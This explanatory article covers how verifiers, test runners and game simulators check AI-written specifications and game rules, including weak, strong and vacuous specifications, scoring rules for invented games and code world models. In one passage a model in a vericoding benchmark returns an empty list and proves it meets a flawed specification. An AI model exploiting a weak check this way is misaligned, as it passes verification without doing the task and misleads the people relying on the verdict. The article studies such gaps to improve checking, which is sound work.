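# Checking AI-written game rules, specifications and other formal artefacts with automated verifiers

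## What does it mean to check a formal artefact automatically?

A formal language is a notation whose rules fix exactly what each well-formed text means. Programming languages are the familiar example, but others describe the rules of board games, the behaviour of network protocols and the steps of mathematical proofs. A *formal artefact* is a text in such a language, such as a file of game rules, a contract attached to a function, a model of a system or a proof. Large language models now write all of these, often from a few sentences of ordinary English. Because the meaning of the text is fixed, a second program, called a *checker*, can examine it and accept or reject it without human judgement.

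Checkers appeal to people who evaluate AI systems because an artefact that is hard to produce can still be easy to check. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing. An AI writes the design program, and a fixed routine measures the geometry and accepts the design only if it conforms. People still have to judge whether the spar is good engineering in other respects. Similarly, in mathematics, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far too long for most people to audit, but the theorem's statement is short. Miranda (2026) points out in *Asking the Right Question* that if both are written in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs, a program checks the proof and a person only has to check the statement. Trust in the result then depends on the statement and the checker, not on the reliability of the AI that generated the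 proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement for AI-written programs and specifications too.

A checker also takes little compute, returns the same verdict each time, and is unaffected by a confident explanation of a wrong answer. The usual alternative is a second language model acting as judge. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a judge missed 26% of the failures that its own test-based checker caught. Developers can also use a checker's verdict as a training reward. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) sets three conditions for relying on that verdict: the check must execute correctly, its acceptance conditions must represent the task, and the model must be unable to tamper with it. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

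### What a checker can compare

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another reading drops every number that occurs more than once and gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model asked for this function will typically write the first version, which is wrong if the user meant the second.

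An automatic check involves the artefact, in this case the program, and the user's intention. It may also involve another written object to compare the artefact with, such as a set of test cases, a *reference* (a trusted version, usually written by people) or a *specification*. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. For a single function, it consists of a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the function must handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines the outputs that count as right. Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

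A checker can show that the program returning [1, 2, 3, 4] violates this postcondition, but not whether the program or the postcondition matches what the user intended, because that intention is not written down anywhere. An artefact is *faithful* if it allows exactly the behaviour that its author or user intended. Throughout this subject, people want faithful artefacts, but a program can test only whether two texts agree.

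### Five kinds of checker

| Checker | How it reaches a verdict | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Runs the artefact, for example by playing a game under the written rules | Only the games it plays |
| Test runner | Runs a program on listed inputs and compares each output with the expected one | Only the listed inputs |
| Model checker | Searches the states that a model of a system can reach for a run that breaks a stated property | Every run of the model, within any size limits the user sets |
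| Verifier | Turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and tries to prove that the program meets the specification | Every allowed input |
| Proof kernel | Checks each step of a finished proof against a small set of logical rules | Every case the theorem covers |

Dafny and Verus are two verifiers that come up often in work on AI-written specifications. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies programs written in Rust. Both pass formulas to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetical conditions true together. If no values can make "the input is allowed and the output is wrong" true, the program meets its specification. Proof kernels are part of proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle.

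The difference between sampled cases and all cases matters in practice. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote cryptographic software and checked it with a verifier, with published test vectors and by connecting it to independent programs. In one encryption scheme, the agent's code packed a fixed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. The verifier had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors such as overflow, and this fault causes none. The tests for the smallest setting also passed, and only the test vectors for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

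Sampling can miss errors, but a verifier can fail to prove something that is true. A failed test provides a concrete input on which something went wrong, whereas a failed proof may mean only that the solver did not find the argument. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that adds neighbouring numbers in a list. Dafny could not prove that the function's specification allowed only one answer until someone added an intermediate step stating that two lists with equal entries at every position are the same list. For this reason, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a rejected obligation as a failed proof attempt, never as a demonstrated error. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure when a verifier does the checking, and the reverse is true for tests.

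When the solver cannot find a proof, a proof kernel can check a written one instead. The SMT solvers could not prove two obligations in Philipp's software, so the agent wrote the proofs in Isabelle, whose kernel only has to check each step.

### The ladder of verdicts

An artefact can receive four verdicts, each harder to get than the last: it parses, it runs, it agrees with another written object, and it is faithful.

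Suppose someone asks an AI for the rules of noughts and crosses on a four-by-four board, where four in a row wins. A parser can check that the rule file is grammatical. A simulator can check that it runs, by playing a few thousand random games to the end without a crash. If a trusted version of the game exists, a program can play the same moves in both and check that the winners match. But the request doesn't specify whether diagonals count. If the trusted version doesn't treat diagonals as the person intended, the rules can pass all three checks and still be wrong.

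The second rung is a little different for specifications, which usually describe a program and do not themselves run. Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 AI-generated files, each meant to hold a Rust function, its specification and a proof. Of these, 1,814 failed to parse. Another 2,990 failed the checks on names and types, which are roughly the equivalent of "it runs" here. A further 1,778 failed at the proof stage. Verus accepted the remaining 7,134, about 52%. None of these checks required human judgement. This *verifier acceptance* means that a program meets the specification supplied with it. Since the AI wrote that specification too, acceptance does not show that it was the right one.

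In Lahiri's view, only the user can be the final authority on a specification. Automating the fourth rung therefore requires a written stand-in for the user, such as a reference, a collection of right and wrong answers, or a published standard turned into formulas. The verifier then checks whether the specification agrees with the stand-in, not whether it is faithful. This is the third rung again with a better-chosen point of comparison, and the result is only as good as the stand-in.

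Philipp's collection has a clear case of this. The standard for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, derives each session key by hashing four items in a set order. The agent swapped two of them. The verifier proved every obligation it had, because none of them covered the order, and the opening handshake with another program succeeded. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. OpenSSH was a good stand-in for the standard's intended meaning because it was written by other people, who had not misread the standard as the agent had.

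### A sorting function that returns nothing

The standard illustration of an unfaithful specification is sorting. Let *x* be the input list and *y* the output, and take as the whole postcondition that *y* is in order:

for all positions *i* < *j* in *y*, *y*[*i*] ≤ *y*[*j*].

A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies the postcondition, because an empty list has no pair of entries that could be out of order. A verifier will correctly accept this function for every possible input. It will also accept a function that always returns [7].

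The fix is to require that the output also contain the same items as the input. *Week 9*, a chapter of an online programming course in Lean, states this second condition as a requirement that *y* be a permutation of *x*, with each item occurring as many times as before. For the input [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] meets both conditions. The number of occurrences matters because [1, 3] would also pass if "the same items" meant only that every item in one list occurs in the other. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two conditions, and gives the simpler membership test only for lists without repeated elements.

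This is more than a classroom trick. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was supposed to describe sorting a list and removing its duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required, for every number *n*:

*n* is in the output if and only if *n* is in the input and the output contains exactly one copy of *n*.

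A model returned the empty list and proved it correct. When the output is empty, "*n* is in the output" is false for every *n*, and so is "the output contains exactly one copy of *n*", so the two sides of the specification always agree. The clause about one copy was evidently meant to forbid duplicates, but its placement allowed the empty list. The file also gave a sample input with the expected answer [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], but only in a comment, which has no effect on the proof.

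People miss this kind of gap too. Lahiri reports a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong, for finding the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and no element to appear twice, so an empty list would again satisfy it. Changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both arrays" to "if and only if" would require the result to include every common element.

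### Too weak, too strong and vacuous

A specification is *too weak* if it accepts wrong behaviour, as the first sorting postcondition does, and *too strong* if it rejects right behaviour. If the sorting specification used < instead of ≤, no output would satisfy it for [3, 1, 3], and every correct sorting program would fail. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a weak specification may lead a verifier to certify an incorrect program, while a strong one may keep a correct program from verifying.

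One specification can have both faults. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Its precondition requires a non-empty array, and its postcondition requires a result at least as large as every element. The postcondition is too weak, since it would accept 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The precondition is too strong, since it excludes the empty array, which the function handles correctly. A strong precondition makes a specification more permissive, although it looks strict, because the program may do anything on the inputs that the precondition excludes. A version of the function that returned 99 for the empty array would also verify.

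A *vacuous* specification is one that a program meets trivially, either because the precondition allows no input or because the postcondition accepts every output, as `ensures true` does in Dafny. In model checking, the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds vacuously in any system that never sends a request. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chip designs, describes a test for vacuity that replaces one part of the formula first with "true" and then with "false" to see whether the verdict changes. If the property still holds with "grant" replaced by "false", it does not depend on grants.

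Silva and colleagues define related terms by counting. For an allowed input *x*, let *A*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts. In their usage a specification is

- strong if it allows at least one input and *A*(*x*) has exactly one member for every allowed *x*,
- weak if *A*(*x*) has more than one member for some allowed *x*,
- infeasible if *A*(*x*) is empty for some allowed *x*,
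- vacuous if there are no allowed inputs.

These definitions don't depend on what anyone intended, so a machine can apply them. For the same reason, a specification that is weak by these definitions isn't necessarily too weak. If a route planner may return any of several equally short routes, its specification accepts more than one output but can still be faithful to what was intended. A strong specification can also be useless, such as one that requires sorting in descending order when the user wanted ascending order.

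### "Sound" and "complete"

Many papers report their results as rates of "soundness" and "completeness", and they do not agree on which is which. For Agarwal and colleagues, a sound specification accepts nothing wrong. For Lahiri, a sound specification is one that does not reject valid implementations, so it may accept a great deal that is wrong, and rejecting the wrong implementations is what he calls completeness. The sorting postcondition that requires only an ordered output gets opposite labels:

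| Work | The specification is held against | "Sound" means | "The output is in order", alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | The informal problem statement | It accepts only what the statement accepts | Unsound, complete |
| Wang and colleagues | A reference specification | It accepts only what the reference accepts | Unsound, complete |
| Huang and colleagues | The program | It accepts everything the program does | Sound, incomplete |
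| Lahiri | Correct behaviour, as sampled by tests | It rejects nothing correct | Sound, incomplete |

Huang and colleagues also differ in defining soundness and completeness relative to the program as it stands. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the bug exactly is therefore both sound and complete.

Even the two works that agree on whole specifications define soundness differently for preconditions. Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition sound if it accepts no invalid input, whereas Wang and colleagues call it sound if it accepts every input that the reference accepts, which is nearly the reverse. Wang and colleagues read a specification as an implication, in which the postcondition must hold whenever the precondition does. Excluding a valid input then makes the specification looser, because any output becomes acceptable for that input. Agarwal and colleagues treat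 the precondition as a separate list of valid inputs, so excluding one makes the specification stricter. Comparing soundness rates from the two papers therefore requires first working out which mistakes count towards each rate, separately for the precondition and the postcondition.

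## How can a simulator judge a game that an AI has invented?

When an AI translates the rules of chess into code, a checker can compare its version with a trusted one (see the next section). A newly invented game has no trusted version. Its rules are whatever its file defines, so they can't be mistranslated, but they can still make a bad game, such as one that never ends or one that the first player always wins. A simulator can find many such faults by playing the game repeatedly and counting the results. These results depend heavily on the simulated players. A game that looks fair when both sides play randomly can be hopeless for one side when both play well.

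### Languages for writing game rules

A *game description language* is a formal language for writing the rules of many different games so that one engine can run them all. An AI that invents a game in such a language only has to write a short file, not a whole program. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) counts the Stanford Game Description Language (GDL) among the most influential of these languages. A GDL file consists of logical statements about which facts hold at the start, which moves are legal and which facts hold after each move. The International General Game Playing Competition used GDL to test programs that have to play many different games. Later languages mostly replaced formal logic with a notation that is easier for people to read.

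The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) describes grid-based arcade games. A VGDL file lists the objects in the game, the symbols that represent them on the level map, what happens when two objects collide, and how the game ends. For example, the line `avatar wall > stepBack` means the player's character steps back when it runs into a wall.

Ludii covers board games and has a library of more than 1,400 of them. Its files combine keywords for common components of games, such as "board", "piece", "step" and "hop". The complete file for Havannah, a game by Christian Freeling, is about twenty lines long. Todd, Padula and colleagues (2024), in *GAVEL*, reproduce it, and these are the lines that matter most:

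| Line in the Ludii file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(board (hex 8))` | The board is a hexagon with eight cells along each side |
| `(play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))` | On each turn, the player adds a piece to any empty cell |
| `(is Loop)` | A player wins by forming a closed loop of pieces |
| `(is Connected 3 SidesNoCorners)` | Connecting three sides of the board also wins, and corners don't count as sides |
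| `(is Connected 2 Corners)` | So does connecting two corners |

### From a rule file to a playout

The engine parses the file, breaking each rule into its parts, and then compiles those parts into a program. In Ludax, a faster language modelled on Ludii, the winning condition "four stones in a row or a two-by-two square" becomes two small functions that each return true or false for a given position, and a third that combines their results. The compiler also builds a function that marks each move as legal or illegal in the current position.

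A *playout* is one complete simulated game. The engine lists the legal moves, a player picks one, and the engine updates the board and checks whether the game is over, repeating these steps until it is. Playouts take very little computation when players choose moves at random. Ludax runs many games in parallel on a graphics processor, and in one comparison it ran the board game Hex about 450 times as fast as Ludii.

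A file can fail at any of these stages. It may contain a grammatical error, leave the board undefined, or give a chess-like game no pieces to move. A harder case is a file that runs without errors but makes no sense. In *Game Generation via Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhao and Liu (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemma 7B to write a maze game in VGDL. They used seven prompts, ranging from a bare request to one with a grammar and example games, and made ten attempts with each.

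In the maze, touching the goal should remove it, and the player wins when no goals are left. VGDL's `killSprite` command removes the object named first, so the correct rule is `goal avatar > killSprite`. The models wrote `avatar goal > killSprite`, which removes the player instead. With one of the longer prompts, all ten of GPT-4's files parsed, but none was correct. When the researchers asked what the line meant, the models typically answered that it removed the goal, and pointing out the mistake didn't lead them to fix it.

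Hu and colleagues suspected that the models were reading the line as an English sentence, with the avatar as its subject. So they changed the game description language by adding a command that removes the second object. With that command and the fullest prompt, GPT-4 produced ten correct games out of ten, but GPT-3.5 produced only one.

These models are old, but an engine would accept the same mistake from a newer one. Hu and colleagues caught the mistake with conditions written for mazes, which are no help with a game that nobody has thought of before. Playouts are more general. The broken maze can't be won, so counting wins across playouts would expose it.

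### Twelve stones

Once a game runs, a simulator can count how many playouts finish, how many end in a draw, how often each seat wins and how often a strong player beats a weak one. The balance between seats is the easiest of these to get wrong.

Suppose an AI invents the following game. There are 12 stones on the table, two players take turns removing one, two or three of them, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Let *p*(*n*) be the chance that the player about to move wins with *n* stones left, when both players choose at random among the legal moves. With no stones left, the opponent has just taken the last one, so *p*(0) = 0. Otherwise the player moves, and then wins exactly when the opponent loses from the new position. For three or more stones this gives

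*p*(*n*) = 1 − [*p*(*n*−1) + *p*(*n*−2) + *p*(*n*−3)] / 3.

With one or two stones, there are fewer legal moves to average over. So *p*(1) = 1, *p*(2) = 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, *p*(3) = 1 − (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2 and *p*(4) = 1 − (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/3. Continuing up to 12:

| Stones left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (%) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 51.3 | 49.6 |

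A competent second player wins every time, even though the game looks almost perfectly fair in random playouts, where the first player wins 49.6%. If the first player takes one stone, the second takes three; if the first takes two, the second takes two; and if the first takes three, the second takes one. Each pair of turns removes four stones, so the first player faces 12, then 8, then 4, and the second player takes the last stone.

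Running a million playouts would only make the 49.6% estimate more precise. Random play shows that four stones is a bad position, but the signal shrinks to a few points at eight stones and almost vanishes at twelve, so a balance test needs players who can find the winning replies.

### GAVEL's scoring rule

GAVEL invents board games by altering Ludii files. It uses CodeLlama-13b, a language model for code, which was trained further on 574 games to fill in one hidden bracketed expression at a time. To make a new game, GAVEL removes an expression from an existing game and uses the model to write a replacement. It starts from 14 games that were not in the training data. It sorts the results into a grid of 1,600 cells by their features, keeps the best-scoring game in each cell, and alters those games in turn.

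The score comes from a sequence of tests:

1. A file that doesn't compile gets −3.
2. A file that compiles but gives an unplayable game gets −2.
3. Random players then play 100 games. The file gets −1 if the two seats' win rates differ by more than 50 percentage points, or if fewer than half of the positions offer a choice of moves.
4. If the game survives, better players play it ten times. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations, and they have a quarter of a second per move. A game that goes beyond 50 moves per player counts as a draw.

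Those ten playouts provide five numbers between 0 and 1: balance (one minus the gap in win rates), decisiveness (the share of games without a draw), completion (the share that reach an end), agency (the share of turns with more than one legal move) and coverage (the share of the board that pieces occupy at some point). A sixth number, strategic depth, is the share of ten further games that a tree-search player wins against a random one. The final score is their harmonic mean,

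*f* = 6 / (1/*v*₁ + 1/*v*₂ + … + 1/*v*₆),

after raising any value below 0.01 to 0.01.

The stone game passes the random stage easily. At the next stage, a quarter of a second is enough to search a game this small, so the second player should win all ten playouts and balance should fall to the minimum of 0.01. Even if the other five values were perfect, the score would be 6/(5 + 100), or about 0.06. An ordinary average would give 0.84. Todd and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it gives a low score to a game that does well on most measures but terribly on one.

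The rule handles luck less well. In a game of pure chance, a tree-search player beats a random player half the time, so strategic depth is about 0.5. If the other five values are perfect, the game still scores 6/(5 + 2), or 0.86, even though skill has no effect. Ten playouts is also a small sample. In a fair game without draws, the two seats' win rates over ten games differ by about 25 percentage points on average.

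In each run, GAVEL generated up to 4,500 altered games. Averaged over three runs, about 107 cells of the grid held a game scoring above 0.5, and about 22 of those cells contained no existing Ludii game. GPT-4o, given the same 14 games to modify and the same number of attempts, filled 81 cells, 15 of them new. The difference in total cells is statistically significant, so the search does find more variety that meets the scoring rule. How much of that variety is new remains uncertain, because the difference in new cells isn't significant.

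### Games with trained opponents

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model invent 1,000 two-player games, writing a rulebook and then a Python program for each. Their benchmark, gg-bench, contains the 126 games that passed the filters. The researchers first dropped programs that crashed, or that raised errors even when random players chose only from the program's own list of legal moves. GPT-4o-mini then played the remaining games, and the researchers dropped any that took more than 100 moves or an hour and a half. Many early drafts never ended because their programs checked for a win incorrectly.

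For the last filter, an agent learned each game by playing against itself, and the researchers saved four versions of the agent during training. They kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the opponent for language models, which guarantees that the opponent is beatable.

Filtering changed the mix of games as well as their quality. Combat games fell from 31% of the drafts to 9% of the final set, while number games rose from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the games. When GPT-4o wrote the 1,000 games, only ten survived, and eight of those were close copies of noughts and crosses.

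None of the filters tests whether a game is balanced between the two players. Although the prompt told o1 to avoid anything like Nim, the family that includes the twelve-stone game, the set includes Reach 27. Players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Hitting 27 exactly wins, and going over loses. This is essentially the stone game, except that the first player can always win. They start with 7, then answer each move with the number that makes the two add up to 10, which brings the total to 17 and then 27.

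Divide and Conquer looks worse. Players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors, and whoever reaches 1 wins. If the number is 60, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, the game always takes four divisions, so the second player wins whatever anyone does. Unless the full rulebook adds something to this summary, the players' choices never affect who wins. Verma and colleagues checked this game and nine others by hand and found that its program implemented the rulebook correctly, but a correct program doesn't make the game worth playing.

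A game like that could have passed the 80% test by luck alone if each pair of saved agents played six games, which seems to be what the researchers did. In a coin-tossing game, one member of a given pair wins at least five out of six about 22% of the time. Four agents make six pairs, so the chance that at least one pair passes is about 77%. Such games can make up no more than about 15% of gg-bench, however, because even a weak model would win half of them, and the weakest model tested won only 7.4% of its games overall.

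The other scores also suggest that skill matters in most of the games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won about 9% of their games, while the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won between 31% and 36%. No one appears to have published gg-bench scores for later models.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models, which it tested on newly generated card games. A conventional program assembled the games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions and card swaps, then screened them by random play. It rejected a game if, for example, one seat won more than 65% of the deals that had a winner. Of 12,351 drafts, 2,000 passed. The stone game would also have passed that balance limit. The tournament didn't depend on the limit, though, because each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped.

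Of the 50 games in the tournament, 27 were small enough to solve exactly. On these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move that was optimal against perfect play in 99.1% of its decisions. Models this strong would probably beat many of gg-bench's opponents. They could also make good playtesters, although the hardest games in *GENSTRAT* are too large to solve, so nobody can confirm that the models play those perfectly.

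Invented games also raise a smaller version of the translation problem, since players read the rulebook but the simulator runs code that may not match it. All ten games checked were correct, but an error rate of about one in four across gg-bench could still produce that result. Shadarevian and colleagues later found 12 rulebooks that were wrong about when a player pays a hidden cost. Rerunning the affected games with corrected text and code moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

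### Balanced for whom?

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models as the players and lets a separate program adjust the rules. Its test game, CivMini, is a small war game on a seven-by-seven grid. The Empire has farmers and soldiers, and the Nomads have fast cavalry. Twelve numbers can vary, such as the damage per attack and the cost of a new unit, which gives about 19 billion combinations. For each combination it tries, two language models read the rulebook and play between 16 and 64 games. An optimiser then uses all the results so far to choose the next combination. It tries to minimise

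*L* = |*w*_E − 0.5| + |*w*_N − 0.5| + 0.5 *w*_D,

where *w*_E and *w*_N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and *w*_D is the share of draws. A 60–40 split without draws gives 0.2. If one side always wins, *L* is 1, and if every game is a draw it is 1.5.

With the researchers' initial numbers, the Empire won every game. After tuning, it won 47.6% of 500 games. Three separate optimisation runs also ended close to even, so the result doesn't seem to be a fluke.

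But the numbers are only fair for certain players. The researchers used a weak model with 2 billion parameters and a strong one with 8 billion, and tuned the game separately for each pairing. They then had every pairing play each tuned version 100 times. The table gives the percentage of games that the Empire won:

| Game tuned for | Both weak | Only Nomads strong | Only Empire strong | Both strong |
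|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 48 | 32 | 73 | 55 |
| Only Nomads strong | 81 | 47 | 91 | 75 |
| Only Empire strong | 37 | 6 | 52 | 29 |
| Both strong | 53 | 24 | 81 | 51 |

Each version is close to even for the pairing it was tuned for. Versions tuned for two equal players also stay roughly even for two equal players of the other strength. When the players are unequal, the optimiser compensates by strengthening the weaker player's side. As a result, in the version tuned for a strong Empire and weak Nomads, the Empire wins only 29% of games between two strong players.

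The researchers also tested the game on three people, who won 55 of 60 games against the weak model and 48 of 60 against the strong one. The models that tuned the game were therefore clearly worse at it than the human players. When the participants played each other, the Empire won 53.3% of 60 games. That is reassuring, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 41% to 65%, and the same three people played all the games. The result also leaves the problem with the stones unresolved, because one side may have a winning strategy that neither the models nor the participants found.

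### What people add

A game can end on time, have no draws and be perfectly balanced, and still bore its players. Todd and colleagues say that a good score is far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting, so they gave promising high-scoring games to people who know Ludii's library well. One game that stood out was a descendant of Yavalath, which was also invented by a computer program. In Yavalath, four pieces in a row win, but a player who makes three in a row first loses. GAVEL's version changes these numbers to five and four, and adds the capturing rule from Go, in which surrounded pieces come off the board. A single move can therefore break up the opponent's defence and threaten to win at the same time.

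The human review also helped to show that some games contained equipment that the rules never use, such as dice that nobody rolls. The scoring rule doesn't catch this fault, and GAVEL had no simple way to detect it because Ludii doesn't record which rules are used during a playout.

GAVEL's scoring rule can reject good games as well as accept bad ones. For example, its limit of 50 moves per player would turn most full-length games of Go into draws. Todd and colleagues accept this to keep the amount of computation manageable.

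People who ask for a particular game may care more about getting the game they wanted than about whether it is interesting in general. *RTSGameBench* (2026), a benchmark built around strategy games, tries to measure how well a game matches the request. It derives a list of expected behaviours from the user's request and a design document, and counts how many of them occur in play. It also records which of two generated games people prefer.

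Language models might eventually supply some of these opinions. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares the assessments that models and people make of games before playing them. But a model's opinion would need checking against human ratings, which are still scarce for GAVEL's games. Todd and colleagues suggest a larger study with ordinary players to find out which games people enjoy and which features of the rules go with that enjoyment.

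## How can a simulator tell whether an AI has translated known rules correctly?

When an AI writes the rules of an existing game, a checker can compare its version with a trusted program for that game. The checker normally compares only a sample of moves, mostly from random playouts, which is enough to catch mistakes in rules that come up often. The test is much weaker for rules that matter only when the players are good. An AI's version can omit such a rule and still match the trusted program on every sampled move, and a player relying on that version can then lose games because of the omission.

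### What the AI has to write

A *code world model* is a program, written by a language model, that implements the rules of a game. A conventional planner, such as the Monte Carlo tree search that GAVEL's better players used, searches over this program and chooses the moves, so the language model doesn't choose any. If the program has a rule wrong, the planner searches a slightly different game from the one being played.

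The program has to supply a fixed set of functions:

| Function | What it returns | In noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The starting position | An empty board, with X to move |
| Legal moves | The moves the current player may make | Any empty square |
| Transition | The position after a given move | The new mark appears and the turn passes |
| Termination | Whether the game is over | True after three in a row or on a full board |
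| Reward | Each player's result | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw |

Games with dice or cards need a few more functions. One gives the probability of each roll or deal, and another gives the part of the position that each player can see. An *inference function* uses what a player has seen to work out which hidden cards the opponent might hold.

The usual measure of correctness is *transition accuracy*, the share of moves on which the AI's program and the true game agree. To calculate it, the checker records the moves of some playouts in the true game and replays each move in the program. Developers typically accept the program once its accuracy on this sample reaches 100%.

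### Writing rules and choosing moves

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and five complete playouts between random players. Gemini wrote a program to implement the rules, and every move in the playouts became a test of it. When a test failed, the system sent Gemini the error message and asked for a corrected version. The system kept several versions and chose which to repair next, favouring those that passed many tests or had received few repairs. It stopped when a version passed every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini.

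The researchers tested this on ten games, five of which have hidden information. They invented four of the games themselves so that Gemini couldn't have seen code for them. They measured accuracy on 10,000 new moves, from games in which some players moved at random and others used tree search on the true rules. The programs got every move right in four of the five games without hidden information, and 99.93% right in the fifth, backgammon. These five games took between 2 and 17 calls to Gemini on average. Gin rummy was much harder, probably because its scoring has several stages, and its programs were still only about 75% accurate after 500 calls.

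Next came matches. The planner with Gemini's rules played 200 games of each kind against Gemini choosing its own moves, and another 200 against the same sort of planner with the true rules. These are the results for the games without hidden information:

| Game | Wins against Gemini | Of these, Gemini forfeited | Wins–draws–losses against the planner with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | 0–200–0 |
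| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 97–0–103 |
| Larger noughts and crosses | 182 | 0 | 125–0–75 |
| Small chess variant | 200 | 189 | 67–73–60 |
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 15–0–185 |

In the matches against Gemini, players had no list of legal moves, and Gemini forfeited whenever it tried an illegal one. Its losses in backgammon and the chess variant therefore mostly show that it couldn't keep to the rules. The results for Connect Four and the larger noughts and crosses are better evidence that searching over AI-written rules beats choosing moves directly.

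The last column is more informative about the translations. Results in three of the games are close to even. In the larger noughts and crosses, the AI's side also had an AI-written function for judging positions, which may explain why it won more often than its opponent. But in backgammon it lost 185 of 200 games, which couldn't have been predicted from an accuracy of 99.93%. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good in all five games, which doesn't fit the backgammon result, and they don't explain the losses.

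The player using the AI-written rules matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. One of the nine was gin rummy, where Gemini forfeited almost every game. But the player using the AI-written rules forfeited 94% of its gin rummy games against a planner that had the true rules.

### Written rules without a trusted program

Many games have a rulebook but no reference program. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) generated 360 unfamiliar games from rules in ordinary language to compare search algorithms. To find out how far they could trust this process, they also applied it to the Wikipedia rules of 38 known games and compared the results with OpenSpiel, a widely used library of game programs. All 38 passed the tests of legal moves, game endings and payoff symmetry.

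This is encouraging, but a language model may remember code for well-known games, which it can't do for the 360 new ones. The calibration therefore probably overstates how reliable the code for the new games is.

Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, built a test that needs no reference program. It has four parts:

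1. The code must compile and contain all the required functions.
2. In 100 random playouts, it must behave like a game. For example, a finished game must have no legal moves left, and the same move from the same position must always lead to the same result.
3. It must reproduce about five short scenarios, which a stronger language model wrote from the rules. These cover events such as a win or an attempt at an illegal move.
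4. In games with hidden information, the inference function must produce histories that fit what the player saw.

The researchers used the combined score as a reward to train a small, 3-billion-parameter model. On seven games kept out of the training, its programs passed 86% of the checks in the first part and 75% in the second, but only 14% of the scenarios. GPT-4o, a larger but now old model, scored 98%, 85% and 34%. So these models could often write a working game that didn't match the rulebook. The scenarios are also an imperfect test of whether a program follows the rules, since the model that wrote them can misread the rules. Serapio and colleagues add that, because they never used the programs to play, a program could pass every check and scenario and still contain bugs that harm planning.

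When the games are tiny, people can compare the translation with the rules themselves. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025) used language models to turn written game-theory scenarios into formal game trees. Lehrach and colleagues report that the largest had 25 decision points, and Serapio and colleagues report that the trees were then checked by hand against the rules.

For larger games, a second translation can replace the missing reference. In *GameSmith* (2026), a language model from a different family translates each newly invented game from the same specification, without seeing the first version. The system replays both versions and rejects the game if any outcome differs. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not the omission of a rule from the specification, because both versions will lack that rule.

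### The tiebreak at move 100

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, a preprint by Aguilar Martín (2026), studies a case where a rule is omitted. It starts with small games whose rules are complete, and there it found no problem with the usual test, which uses random playouts. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 reachable positions, so Aguilar Martín could check all of them, and a program that had passed the test was correct everywhere that mattered to a planner. In three larger games, the programs either failed the test or agreed with the true game on the positions that a planner visits, apart from a tiny discrepancy in one game.

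He then looked for a rule that random playouts would miss but that would matter to skilled players, which proved difficult. In Connect Four, for instance, he tried adding a rule that filling the top centre square wins. Skilled players can exploit it, but it also decides 12% of random games, so random playouts would soon reveal that a program lacked it. Another rule, which gives the win to whoever fills the last square of the board, never decided a random game, but it made no difference to skilled play either.

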